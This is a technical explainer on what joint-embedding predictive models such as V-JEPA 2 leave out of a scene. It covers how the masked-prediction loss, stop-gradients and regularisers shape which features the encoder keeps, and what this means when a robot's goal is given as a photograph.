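# What joint-embedding predictive models leave out of a scene, and what that means for goals given as images

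## Predicting encodings instead of pixels, and using them as goals

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a design for training neural networks on images and video without human labels. The network receives part of an image or clip and predicts a numerical description of the rest. The network itself produces the descriptions it learns to predict. Many other label-free methods predict the missing pixels instead. Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, proposed the design in 2022. Meta's researchers followed with I-JEPA for still images, V-JEPA for video and, in 2025, V-JEPA 2. An extension, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), controls a robot arm. A person supplies a photograph of the desired state, and the system searches for movements whose predicted result matches it, comparing descriptions rather than pixels.

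The designers argue that this kind of training makes a network ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Ignoring them is probably worthwhile for recognising what happens in a video. When the same encodings define a robot's goal, it also matters whether the person setting the goal cares about any of those details.

### Encoder, latent and predictor

An *encoder* is a network that turns an image or a video into a list of numbers, called the *latent*. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* gives the example of line drawings of cylinders. An encoder could learn to reduce the thousands of pixels in each drawing to a few numbers for the cylinder's height, width, orientation and location.

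The example misleads on one point, because a latent can contain more numbers than the picture it encodes. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the encoder divides a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and produces 1,408 numbers for each patch. That makes about 360,000 numbers, compared with about 197,000 colour values in the frame. A shortage of numbers therefore does not by itself explain why a detail goes missing, and much of the explanation lies in how the encoder is trained.

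The *predictor* is a second network that estimates a missing or future latent from the latent it receives. Training a V-JEPA model involves blanking out the same region in every frame of a clip and passing the rest, the *context*, through the encoder. The *target encoder*, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, processes the complete clip. The predictor learns to match the *target*, which is the target encoder's output for the blanked region.

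Suppose the blanked region contains the crown of a tree on a windy day. A network that predicts pixels has a fixed target, the camera's recording, and cannot learn to place every leaf. The best it can do is something like a greenish average, so some error remains on every such clip. A network that predicts latents has a target that shifts during training, because the target encoder follows the encoder. Its error can fall because the predictor improves, or because the encoder stops encoding where the leaves are. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes this as a change in what the latent has to preserve, from everything needed to rebuild the observation to information for predicting another latent.

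If an encoder gave every input the same encoding, prediction would be trivial but useless. This is called *collapse*, and every JEPA needs some safeguard against it. How much the encoder discards depends on the balance between that safeguard and the prediction error.

### The designers' case

The argument for predicting encodings instead of pixels goes back to LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper about machines that would plan with a learned model of the world. LeCun considers it essentially impossible to predict every pixel of every future frame. Details such as the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond either can't be predicted accurately over a long period or take enormous resources to predict, and a JEPA can leave them out.

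LeCun describes two ways for a JEPA to handle a future that could turn out differently. The first is *invariance* of the encoder, meaning that a change in the scene leaves the latent unchanged, or nearly so. If every arrangement of a tree's leaves yields the same latent, the predictor doesn't have to predict the arrangement. The second is an additional input to the predictor that represents whatever the context doesn't determine. In his example, a car approaches a fork in the road. Through its invariance, the encoder leaves out the trees along the road and the texture of the sidewalk, while the additional input specifies whether the car goes left or right, so the predictor can produce either outcome.

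V-JEPA 2 doesn't have that additional input. Its predictor receives the latent of the context and markers for the positions of the missing patches, and it returns one prediction. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, made a related criticism of the original V-JEPA, telling Quanta Magazine that it lacks "a proper encoding of uncertainty". So the model has no separate place for uncertainty that matters, such as which branch the car will take, and training handles it the same way it handles the leaves.

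LeCun did not expect prediction alone to pick out what matters. He describes training as settling on a trade-off between how complete the latent is and how predictable it is, with the networks' architecture implicitly determining what counts as predictable. He suggests adding outputs that predict variables known to be relevant to a class of tasks. His full design also contains a configurator, a module that adjusts perception to the task. V-JEPA 2-AC has neither these outputs nor a configurator. Meta's team trained the encoder mostly on internet video, froze it, and then trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings.

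Later papers tend to take up the version of the claim in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). *V-JEPA 2* says that a JEPA learns to represent the predictable aspects of a scene, such as the trajectory of a moving object, and ignores unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf or blade of grass, which pixel-generating models emphasise. This is a rationale for the design, and the paper's six classification benchmarks do not establish which details the encoder has dropped. They test whether the latents support the recognition of actions, scenes and objects.

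Much of this writing uses "unpredictable" and "irrelevant" interchangeably, although they mean different things. LeCun describes encoders that eliminate irrelevant details to make their output more predictable. When Meta announced I-JEPA, it objected that generative methods focus too much on irrelevant details because they try to fill in every missing bit of an inherently unpredictable world. Whether a detail is predictable depends on the rest of the data, but its relevance depends on what someone is trying to do, which can't be determined from any amount of video.

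A feature of a scene can matter and still be hard to predict. Quanta Magazine illustrates the designers' case for predicting encodings instead of pixels with a suburban street full of cars, lights and trees, where a model that works on pixels might focus on the motion of the leaves and miss the colour of the traffic light. But the light's next colour is also hard to predict from a few seconds of video, so training that drops whatever it cannot predict could drop the light along with the leaves. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, raises this concern more generally and demonstrates it in small synthetic environments where a visible cue decides which action earns a reward. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, discuss the traffic light and argue that a JEPA can keep it when its colour helps to predict something else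 in the scene.

LeCun's paper lists traffic lights among the "somewhat unpredictable" events that make the details of a drive hard to forecast. He notes that a driver can ignore them and still predict roughly when the car will arrive. But the driver can't ignore the light at the next junction, because it determines whether to brake.

### A photograph as a goal

A robot's goal can be given as a formula that scores outcomes, a sentence, or a picture of the finished state. V-JEPA 2-AC uses pictures, with no reward or description of the task. Assran and colleagues used them to have robot arms in two laboratories reach for a position, grasp a cup or a box, and pick up an object and place it elsewhere. For the last task, the robot received three pictures in succession, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The encoder turns each picture into a *goal latent*. The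 planner tries out sequences of movements in the predictor and looks for the one whose predicted latent is closest to the goal latent. This distance is called the *energy*.

Assran and colleagues list the reliance on pictures as a limitation, because people may find it more natural to express a goal in language. Someone who says "put the mug next to the sink" mentions only the mug and the sink, while a photograph of that goal also includes the light, the crumbs and the view from the window, all in equal detail. Nothing in the photograph separates the things the person arranged from the things that happened to be there.

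In V-JEPA 2-AC, the encoder determines which details of a goal photograph count. If two arrangements of a room produce the same latent, they are equally far from the goal latent, and the planner treats them as equally good. The encoder's invariances therefore make the goal broader than the one arrangement the person photographed. Where the encoder registers details the person never thought about, the goal becomes narrower than intended, because mismatches in those details also increase the distance. The person sees only the photograph and cannot directly tell which of these has happened. The encoder learned its invariances long before, from a training objective that contained no information about this person or this room.

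### A kitchen counter

In a hypothetical example used throughout this report, a person tidies a kitchen, photographs it, and gives the photo to a robot as the state to restore. The photo shows a mug on the counter, a stove knob turned to off, a jar with a handwritten label, a shadow across the worktop, and leaves moving outside the window. The person wants the mug where it is, the stove off, and that particular jar on the counter, not an otherwise identical jar with a different label. They did not notice the shadow or the leaves.

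| Detail | Does the rest of a clip settle it? | Does the person care? |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the mug | Largely: part of it often shows, and it stays put unless someone moves it | Yes |
| Stove knob | Weakly: a hidden knob could point either way, though a steaming pot would be a clue | Yes |
| Wording of the label | Hardly at all, if the label is out of sight | Yes |
| Shadow | Largely: it follows from the light and the objects | No |
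| Leaves | No | No |

The middle column is a reasoned guess about ordinary video, and trained models may behave differently. The leaves fit the designers' account because they are unpredictable and nobody wants them in the encoding. The mug also fits, since it is predictable and matters to the goal. The shadow is predictable but irrelevant. The label and the knob are the problem cases because they matter to the goal but are hard to predict. V-JEPA blanks the same region in every frame, so if the camera does not move, a label in that region is missing for the whole clip, and the model would have to predict the handwriting from the look of the jar.

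The last column depends on what the person taking the photograph wants. Someone else could take the same photograph because they want the blind low enough to keep the mug in the shade, and then the shadow is the whole purpose of the picture.

### Three ways to lose a detail

When people say a JEPA "ignores" the leaves or the knob, they may mean any of three things, and the differences matter in practice.

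A detail is *averaged out* when the predictor's input doesn't determine it, so the predictor can only give a typical value. Suppose a pan hides a stove knob. If knobs in the training videos were mostly off, the predicted latent will resemble that of a knob turned off, whatever the real knob's setting. The averaging happens in the prediction, and the encoder may still register the knob precisely once someone moves the pan. The robot can check the setting by looking again.

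A detail is *not encoded* when it is in full view but nobody can recover it from the encoder's latent. Photographs of the kitchen with the knob on and with it off then give the same latent, or latents that differ in no usable way. Looking again, improving the predictor or searching longer for plans does not help, because everything after the encoder works from the latent. Levy and colleagues likewise point out that features absent from the latent cannot inform planning, however accurate the predictions are.

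A detail is *outweighed* when it is in the latent but contributes too little to the energy to affect the plan. V-JEPA 2-AC computes the energy by summing the differences between the predicted and goal latents over all 256 patches, weighting each number equally. A stove knob in a photograph of a whole counter may fill a single patch, which is 0.4 percent of the grid. The encoder mixes information between patches, so turning the knob could also change other parts of the latent. Even so, a slightly misplaced mug or a shadow that has moved since the photograph was taken could easily contribute more to the total.

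The three are easy to confuse because the usual evidence for one looks like evidence for another. A JEPA can be said to ignore unpredictable details if it averages the leaves out in its predictions or if it does not encode them at all. Only in the second case does it lose information from a photograph in which the leaves are plainly visible. Researchers usually test for encoding with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on latents from a frozen encoder. Pendharkar used a probe with the cue in view, so his result is about encoding.

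A successful probe does not show that the planner will use the information the probe finds. The probe is trained to find which of the 360,000 numbers carry the position of the stove knob and to give them as much weight as needed, but the energy has no such training. A probe can therefore read the knob's position perfectly from the encoding while the planner chooses movements that put the mug back and leave the stove on.

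## What the masked-prediction loss asks of the encoder

How Meta's team trained the encoder determines whether the latent of the kitchen photograph contains the stove knob's setting. The team trained V-JEPA 2 for up to 252,000 steps, repeating the same procedure on new clips at each step. The procedure comes from I-JEPA, which works on still images and is easier to follow.

### One training step

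*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA. In one version, the model cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches. The encoder, the target encoder and the predictor are all vision transformers, which take in a list of patches and pass information between them, so the latent of each patch also depends on the other patches in the input.

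1. The target encoder processes all 256 patches and outputs a latent for each.
2. The training program picks four rectangular blocks at random, each covering 15 to 20 percent of the image. The target encoder's latents for the patches in these blocks are the targets.
3. The program picks a square block covering 85 to 100 percent of the image and removes every patch that belongs to a target block. What remains is the context, on average about a quarter of the image.
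4. The encoder processes the context patches and nothing else.
5. For each target block, the predictor receives the latent of the context and one *mask token* per missing patch. A mask token is a learned list of numbers, the same for every patch, plus a code for the patch's position. The predictor returns one predicted latent for each mask token.
6. The program computes the loss. It squares the differences between predicted and target latents, adds them up within each block and averages over the four blocks.
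7. The program computes the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to lower it. The target encoder receives no such adjustment. Each of its weights moves a small fraction of the way toward the corresponding weight in the encoder: 0.4 percent at the start of training, and less as training goes on.

The last step sets the target encoder's weights to an exponential moving average of the encoder's earlier weights. A rule called a *stop-gradient* blocks the gradient at the target.

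Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, applied the procedure to video with V-JEPA. The input is a clip of 16 frames, divided into 1,568 patches that each cover 16 by 16 pixels over two consecutive frames. Each clip gets two masks, one of eight small blocks and one of two large blocks, which hide about 90 percent of the patches on average. Every block extends through the whole clip, since the predictor could otherwise fill in a hidden region from a frame where it is visible. They also replaced the squared error with the absolute error, which they found more stable.

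V-JEPA 2 keeps V-JEPA's masks and its absolute error, and Assran and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi,\,\Delta_y}\ \big\|\,P_\phi(\Delta_y,\,E_\theta(x))-\mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\,\big\|_1$$

- $y$ is the complete clip, and $x$ is the same clip without the hidden patches.
- $E_\theta$ is the encoder, with weights $\theta$.
- $P_\phi$ is the predictor, with weights $\phi$.
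- $\Delta_y$ stands for the mask tokens, which mark where the missing patches are.
- $E_{\bar\theta}$ is the target encoder. Its weights $\bar\theta$ are the moving average of $\theta$.
- $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient.
- The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, which the program takes over the hidden patches only.

The symbols under "min" are the weights that training adjusts to reduce the error. The target encoder's weights are not among them.

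| | I-JEPA | V-JEPA | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One image | 16 frames | 16 frames, up to 64 late in training |
| Hidden part | Four blocks; about a quarter of the image stays visible | Blocks through all frames; about a tenth of the clip stays visible | As in V-JEPA |
| Error | Squared | Absolute | Absolute |

The choice of mask strongly affects what the encoder learns. Bardes and colleagues compared their blocks with a mask that hides 90 percent of the picture in small scattered pieces. On Kinetics-400, a labelled video dataset, a probe on the frozen encoder recognised 72.9 percent of the actions when the encoder was trained with blocks and 51.5 percent when it was trained with scattered pieces. For I-JEPA, a probe given only 1 percent of the labels in ImageNet, a labelled photo dataset, scored 54.2 percent with blocks and 17.6 percent with scattered pieces.

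So how predictable a detail is in these models depends partly on the mask. If a block covers half of the stove knob, the visible half shows which way it points, but if the block covers the whole stove, the predictor has little information about the knob. The leaves are an extreme case because, under almost any mask, the visible context is not enough to predict their positions.

### The best available guess

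Suppose one number in the target latent is +1 when the knob is off and −1 when it is on. A real encoder would spread this information over many numbers, but the loss treats each number separately, so one is enough to show what happens. A block hides the stove, and given the rest of the clip, there is a 70 percent chance that the knob is off. The predictor has to output a single value, *a*, between −1 and +1.

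Under absolute error, the expected loss is 0.7 × (1 − a) + 0.3 × (1 + a), or 1 − 0.4a. This falls as *a* rises, so the best guess is +1, with an expected error of 0.6. Under squared error, the expected loss is 0.7 × (1 − a)² + 0.3 × (1 + a)², or 1 − 0.8a + a². This is lowest at *a* = 0.4, where it equals 0.84.

| Predictor's guess | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
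| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 (the mean) | 0.84 | **0.84** |
| +1 (the median) | **0.60** | 1.20 |

Drexel, Kainz and colleagues (2026), in *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging*, apply to JEPAs a standard result that holds for any distribution. Under squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean, which is the average of the target over all cases that share the same context. Under absolute error, it is the conditional median, taken separately for each number in the latent.

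I-JEPA's squared error leads to the mean, a compromise value that belongs to neither setting of the knob. V-JEPA's absolute error leads to the median, which is the value of the more common setting. Here that is "off", so the prediction looks just like that of a knob known to be off. If the chance of "off" dropped from 70 to 51 percent, the mean would fall from 0.4 to 0.02, but the median would still be +1. An ideal V-JEPA predictor would therefore give the same output whether "off" was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than "on".

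The median can also be a latent that matches no possible scene. For example, a knob might have three equally likely settings, which the target encoder represents as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each number is 0 in two of the three settings, so the best prediction is (0, 0, 0), which represents none of them.

These are the best possible predictions, but a real predictor and the encoder that supplies its input both have limited capacity. As Drexel and colleagues point out, the error that remains after training therefore doesn't measure how unpredictable the scene is.

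### What the context does not settle

In the clips where the knob was on, the guess of "off" is badly wrong. Drexel and colleagues prove in a lemma that, on average, these large errors don't push the encoder toward recording anything about knobs.

The gradient for a hidden patch is the product of the sensitivity, which is how far the prediction would move if a weight changed, and the error signal, which is how the loss would change if the prediction moved. The sensitivity depends only on the context, the mask and the current weights, while the error signal also depends on the target. Clips that share the same context but differ behind the mask therefore have the same sensitivity, so their average gradient is that sensitivity multiplied by their average error signal.

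With the knob's numbers and squared error, the error signal is 2 × (prediction − target). If the predictor outputs 0, the signal is −2 in the 70 percent of clips with the knob off and +2 in the rest. The average is −0.8, which moves the prediction up toward 0.4. At 0.4, the signals are −1.2 and +2.8, but their weighted average, 0.7 × (−1.2) + 0.3 × 2.8, is zero. Under absolute error, the signal is always −1 or +1 and averages −0.4, so the prediction rises until it reaches +1.

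In both cases the average depends only on how often the knob is on, given this context, and not on which clips had it on. Drexel and colleagues conclude that details of a target that the context doesn't determine add nothing, on average, to the training signal through the visible path, the route from the visible patches through the encoder and the predictor. They call this dependence on what the context can determine *predictability bias*, and they test its effects using CT scans, where a tumour can be as hard to predict from its surroundings as the knob is.

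Drexel and colleagues set out the lemma's limits. It describes only the average at one moment of training, with all weights fixed. A single training step can still change the weights because a knob happened to be on, and each step adds up many hidden patches that share the same weights. The lemma also covers only details behind the mask. In other clips the knob is visible, and the encoder has to represent it or leave it out.

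For details in the context, Bardes and colleagues argue in the other direction. They suppose that the predictor is always optimal, so that it outputs the conditional median. The only error left is the spread of the target around that median, which the encoder can reduce by putting more information about the visible part of the clip into the latent. They conclude that the encoder must capture as much information about the video as possible.

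Suppose a block hides the stove in 100 clips. The knob is on in 30 of them, and steam rises from a visible pot in 25 of those 30 and in no others. If the encoder leaves out the steam, the predictor always outputs +1, the value for a knob that is off. It is wrong by 2 in 30 clips, so the average error is 0.6. If the encoder keeps the steam, the predictor can output −1 for the 25 clips with steam and +1 for the other 75. It is then wrong in only five clips, and the average error is 0.1. Training therefore favours an encoder that represents steam.

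Bardes and colleagues present this as motivation, not proof. The derivation leaves out the mask tokens and treats the latent as a single number. It also assumes that the predictor stays near optimal, and they only hypothesize that the slowly moving target encoder keeps it there. Their conclusion also goes further than the derivation supports, because encoding more of the context helps only if it narrows down what is behind the mask. The handwriting on the jar's label is fully visible but reveals almost nothing about the rest of the kitchen, so encoding it would barely change the error.

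Leaving the handwriting out would not lower the error either. An ideal predictor can ignore information it has no use for, so a richer latent of the context never makes its best prediction worse. Encoding a visible detail that helps to predict nothing else therefore has little effect on the prediction error. This does not show that training removes such details, but the encoder may still lose them if something else in the training works against them.

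Drexel and colleagues also prove that if someone relabelled which features of the data are important to people, while the data and the current weights stayed the same, neither the expected loss nor the distribution of its gradients would change. Importance can still affect training by accident. For example, if people tend to film the things they care about up close, those things fill more patches.

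### Why "the loss discards the unpredictable" is too quick

According to the designers, the encoder lowers the error by dropping details the predictor cannot guess. Shrinking such a detail would lower the error. If the target encoder represented the knob as ±0.1 instead of ±1, the expected absolute error would fall from 0.6 to 0.06, and the squared error would fall a hundredfold. Dropping the knob would bring both to zero.

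The training procedure does not allow this direct route, because no gradient reaches the target encoder. The targets are fixed within each step, so the error can be reduced only by predicting them better. The target encoder then moves toward the encoder, whose update did not depend on whether the targets could be made easier. V-JEPA's target encoder also moves slowly. At the start of training it covers 0.2 percent of the distance to the encoder at each step, so it would need about 350 steps to halve its distance from an encoder that stood still. By the end it would need about 1,700.

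The stop-gradient also weakens any argument that starts from the minimum of the loss. In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) show that training with a stop-gradient or a moving average avoids collapse, but does not in general minimise the original objective or any other smooth function. For linear networks, they prove that minimising the original objective without either device always ends in collapse. A collapsed encoder has the smallest prediction error of all, and the training procedure is designed to avoid it. The latent that minimises the prediction error therefore isn't necessarily the one that training reaches.

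There is still some indirect pressure on unpredictable details, probably in part from weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. A feature survives only if the gradient keeps rebuilding it, and the lemma implies that the gradient does little to rebuild a detail that doesn't help prediction. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021) works this out for a simplified linear model that learns from pairs of altered copies of the same picture. In this model, a feature vanishes if its variance between copies exceeds 1/(4η) − 1, where η is the strength of the weight decay. The threshold is 1.5 at η = 0.1 and 0.25 at η = 0.2. It reaches zero at η = 0.25, so stronger decay would wipe out even features that never change between copies.

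In an experiment with small photographs, the same work found that stronger weight decay left fewer significant directions in the latents. However, the thresholds apply to the linear model and not to V-JEPA, which raises its weight decay from 0.04 to 0.4 during training. When the I-JEPA team kept weight decay low, accuracy rose from 69.4 to 70.7 percent after they retrained the whole network on 1 percent of the ImageNet labels, but fell from 77.8 to 76.4 percent for a simple probe on the frozen latents. Weaker decay may have preserved more information in a form that is harder to read, but these scores can't show which details were involved.

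The encoder can also shrink a detail without removing it. If it represents the knob's setting as ±0.1 instead of ±1, a probe can still recover the setting by multiplying by ten, provided other variation doesn't swamp it. But the difference between "on" and "off" in the energy falls from 2 to 0.2, so pressure to shrink the detail could leave the knob outweighed by other differences between scenes.

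The target encoder's input is another reason for caution. Even when the predictor averages out a knob, the target encoder's input includes it. Meta's researchers kept the target encoder after training and evaluated both I-JEPA and V-JEPA with its latents.

Giving the target encoder the full image can also weaken a detail, because a transformer can mix the knob's surroundings into the knob's latent. A latent that describes the stove and the counter around the knob is easier to predict than one that describes only the knob's position. The I-JEPA team tested a variant in which the target encoder received only the target block. A probe trained with 1 percent of the ImageNet labels reached 56.1 percent accuracy with that variant, against 67.3 percent with the normal procedure. The surroundings evidently help to produce latents that are good for recognising objects, possibly with some loss of purely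 local detail, though the experiment didn't measure that loss.

The I-JEPA team conjectured that computing the loss on latents lets the target encoder produce targets without irrelevant pixel-level detail, a more careful claim than the later slogan. In their comparison, a version that predicted pixels scored 40.7 percent on the same test, even after longer training, against 66.9 percent for the version that predicted latents. For video the gap was smaller. Bardes and colleagues measured 73.7 percent for latents against 68.6 percent for pixels on Kinetics-400, and 66.2 against 66.0 percent on Something-Something v2, where the motion, rather than the objects, determines the label. Predicting latents gives better features for these tasks, but the comparisons don't show whether it does so by dropping details, or which ones.

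### When the gradient reaches the target

Collapse can also be prevented without a separate target encoder. A single encoder produces both the context latent and the target, and the gradient flows through both. An extra loss term, called a *regulariser*, penalises latents that bunch together. *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced a regulariser named SIGReg, which pushes the latents toward an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same width in every direction.

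*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses SIGReg in a model that predicts the latent of the next video frame from earlier frames and the actions taken. The loss is the squared prediction error plus 0.1 times the regulariser. The regulariser projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions, tests how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve, and averages the results. A collapsed encoder would put all values at one point and fail every test. Training uses neither a stop-gradient nor a moving average.

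The designers' account is closer to the truth for this design. The error from an unpredictable knob now reaches the target directly, and the encoder can reduce it by changing how it represents the knob. Shrinking the knob's number now incurs a penalty, because the regulariser requires a variance of 1 in every direction. If one direction of the latent carries a knob that the context doesn't help predict, the lowest possible squared error along that direction is also 1. If the encoder fills the direction with something predictable instead, the error can drop to nearly zero without a penalty from the regulariser. Training then pushes the encoder to replace the unpredictable knob, not just to shrink it.

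How far predictable features replace unpredictable details should depend on the size of the latent. LeWorldModel describes a whole frame with one vector, from an encoder that uses 192 numbers per patch internally, while V-JEPA 2-AC uses about 360,000 numbers per frame. In a short vector, every unpredictable detail takes up space that a predictable one could use. If the latent has more directions than the scene has predictable features, the regulariser still pushes the latent to vary along the spare directions, and the position of the leaves could supply that variation as well as anything else.

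The argument assumes that the regulariser works as intended. *LeJEPA* claims to prove that an isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution for the worst case among possible later tasks, and that SIGReg prevents collapse by design. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute the target distribution and report that SIGReg doesn't reach it in practice. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a latent is independent of its direction. Das and Chaudhari show that LeJEPA's prediction term makes the two dependent, so it works against the regulariser. Their regulariser, PolarReg, controls length and direction separately, and it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

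If the widths along different directions are unequal in practice, an encoder trained this way can still shrink an unpredictable detail without replacing it. Das and Chaudhari studied LeJEPA. LeWorldModel applies the same regulariser to a different prediction task, so the effect may differ in size there.

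## Which features the training favours

When a latent cannot hold everything in a scene, training keeps some features and loses others. Researchers have proposed several rules for which features it keeps, and have tested them mostly on small artificial videos, where they know every feature and can change one at a time.

### Slowly changing features

JEPAs favour features that change slowly. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained small JEPAs on videos of a single moving dot. Each video has 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and the model receives the dot's displacement between frames as an action. The encoder turns each frame into a latent of 512 numbers. The predictor starts from the first frame's latent and predicts the later ones using only the actions.

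Sobal and colleagues tried two existing methods to prevent collapse. VICReg requires every number in the latent to vary across a batch of videos and penalises correlations between the numbers. SimCLR pushes the latents of different videos apart.

The background behind the dot was either random noise or a small photograph. In some videos it changed at every frame, and in others it stayed the same throughout and differed only between videos. A linear probe was trained to predict the dot's position from the latents. For each kind and strength of background, 100 random training settings were tried and the best was kept, so poor tuning is unlikely to have caused the failures.

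When the background noise changed at every frame, the JEPAs located the dot well and needed no retuning as the noise grew brighter, while a model trained to rebuild the pixels did need it. When the noise stayed fixed, the JEPAs failed to locate the dot, but the pixel model still found it with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. So the designers' account holds for unpredictable noise, but the JEPAs kept the fixed noise, which is perfectly predictable and just as irrelevant to the dot.

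Sobal and colleagues also prove that the training objective permits this. If the encoder copies the background's values into the latent and the predictor outputs its input unchanged, the prediction error is zero. The backgrounds differ between videos, so the latent varies as much as VICReg requires, and its numbers are uncorrelated. The total loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, even though the latent leaves out the dot. The proof doesn't show that training must find this solution.

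Predictability alone cannot explain why training favoured the background over the dot, because the dot was predictable too. Its next position is its current position plus the displacement, which the predictor receives. Copying numbers is probably easier to learn than tracking a moving dot, and a noisy background has far more information than the dot's two coordinates to encode in 512 numbers.

Sobal and colleagues found the same preference in videos of three dots, each in its own colour channel. One dot stays still, in a different place in each video, one moves according to the known actions, and one moves at random. The table gives the typical error in locating each dot, as a fraction of the picture's width.

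| Training method | Still dot | Dot moved by the actions | Dot moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.066 | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.025 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Rebuilding pixels | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.182 |
| Guessing the action from two frames | 0.272 | 0.035 | 0.298 |
| No learning: always answer "centre" | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

The last column doesn't show whether the encoder registered the random dot. The probe reads latents that the predictor has rolled forward from the first frame, and no predictor can follow a dot that moves at random. Even a network trained directly on the positions had an error of 0.180. The column therefore reflects averaging over the dot's possible paths. The column for the dot moved by the actions is more informative, since its path is fully determined and the pixel model followed it almost perfectly.

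Sobal and colleagues used only toy data and two ways of preventing collapse, and they list both as limitations. They suspect that the problem also affects harder tasks. For example, a JEPA trained on dashboard videos might mainly encode the clouds, which are easy to predict, instead of the behaviour of other drivers. Levy and colleagues describe a similar later finding by the Enigma Team. A small pattern added to the videos took up most of the latent when it stayed fixed within each video, but the encoder left it out when it changed every frame.

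### Strongly predictive features in linear networks

In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) studied how deep linear networks change during training. These networks have several layers but none of the nonlinear steps of a real encoder. The encoder in their study learns to predict the output of a target encoder, as in V-JEPA.

Littwin and colleagues look at a simplified case in which a JEPA and a model that rebuilds masked pixels learn similar representations. In this case the JEPA has a bias toward features with a high regression coefficient, which is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the target from the context. If a feature has a slope of 1, a context value one unit higher goes with a target value that is, on average, one unit higher. If the slope is 0, the context doesn't help a straight-line prediction.

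A feature with a high slope is usually highly predictable, but not always. If a feature varies equally in the context and the target, the slope equals the correlation between them. If the target is instead the context value plus noise with three times the context's variance, the slope is still 1, although the context accounts for only a quarter of the target's variance. A bias toward high slopes can therefore favour noisy features.

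Besides linearity, the analysis assumes that features evolve independently, so the present value of one feature carries no information about the future of another. This leaves out cases such as a stove knob that helps to predict steam. Levy and colleagues point out this assumption and say that several related analyses also make it, including Hugues Van Assel's blog post *Feature selection in world models* (2026).

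### When predicting latents beats rebuilding pixels

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which predicting latents works better or worse than reconstructing the input. In its model, every data point has some important components and some that are pure noise. Training adds random disturbances to each point to make altered copies. A reconstruction model learns to recover the original point from a copy, while a joint-embedding model learns to give two copies of the same point similar latents, whose entries must stay uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Both models are linear, so they can be solved exactly.

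They then ask whether each model, given unlimited data, keeps the important components and drops the noise. It does so only if the disturbances resemble the noise closely enough. A number α sets how strongly the disturbances imitate it. Take one important component with variance *s*, which the disturbances blur by an amount *t*, and one noise component with variance γ, which they blur only through α. The general conditions then reduce to:

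- joint embedding drops the noise if α² > *t*/*s*
- reconstruction drops the noise if α² > (γ/*s*)(1 + *t*/*s*) − 1

Suppose *s* is 1 and *t* is 0.5. With weak noise (γ = 0.5), reconstruction drops the noise at any α, because the right-hand side is negative, while joint embedding needs α² above 0.5. With strong noise (γ = 4), joint embedding still needs α² above 0.5, but reconstruction needs it above 5. In this simple case, the method with the lower threshold changes when the noise has the same variance as the important component. Reconstruction uses its capacity on whatever varies most, so it tends to encode strong noise. Joint embedding doesn't have to reproduce the noise, so the noise's strength matters less.

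Tests on real networks are consistent with this. Van Assel and colleagues trained probes on photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise or pixelation. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1 percent for MAE, which rebuilds masked pixels, but by only 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL, which both match latents of altered copies of a photograph. DINO and BYOL are related to the JEPAs that Meta trained on masked video, but their results may not carry over to those models.

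The theory also covers the failure with the moving dot. If α is 0, the noise is identical in both copies. Joint embedding then keeps the noise rather than the important component, because only the noise matches perfectly. A fixed background behaves the same way because it is identical in consecutive frames.

Van Assel and colleagues label the components "important" or "noise" in advance, but a joint-embedding model responds only to how well a component agrees between copies. If a component that someone cares about differs between copies, the model drops it just as it drops noise. A model trained on correct answers doesn't have this problem, because with enough examples it learns which components the answers depend on, whatever the disturbances are.

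### Choosing features as a set

All these rules treat each feature separately. Levy and colleagues argue that a JEPA in effect selects a whole set of features, and that a feature's value to the set depends on the other features in it. They call the selected set the *predictive closure*.

Their argument concerns models that predict the latent of the next frame and use a regulariser to prevent collapse. *Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty in a quantity, measured here in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The *predictive information* of a set of features is the mutual information between their present and next values.

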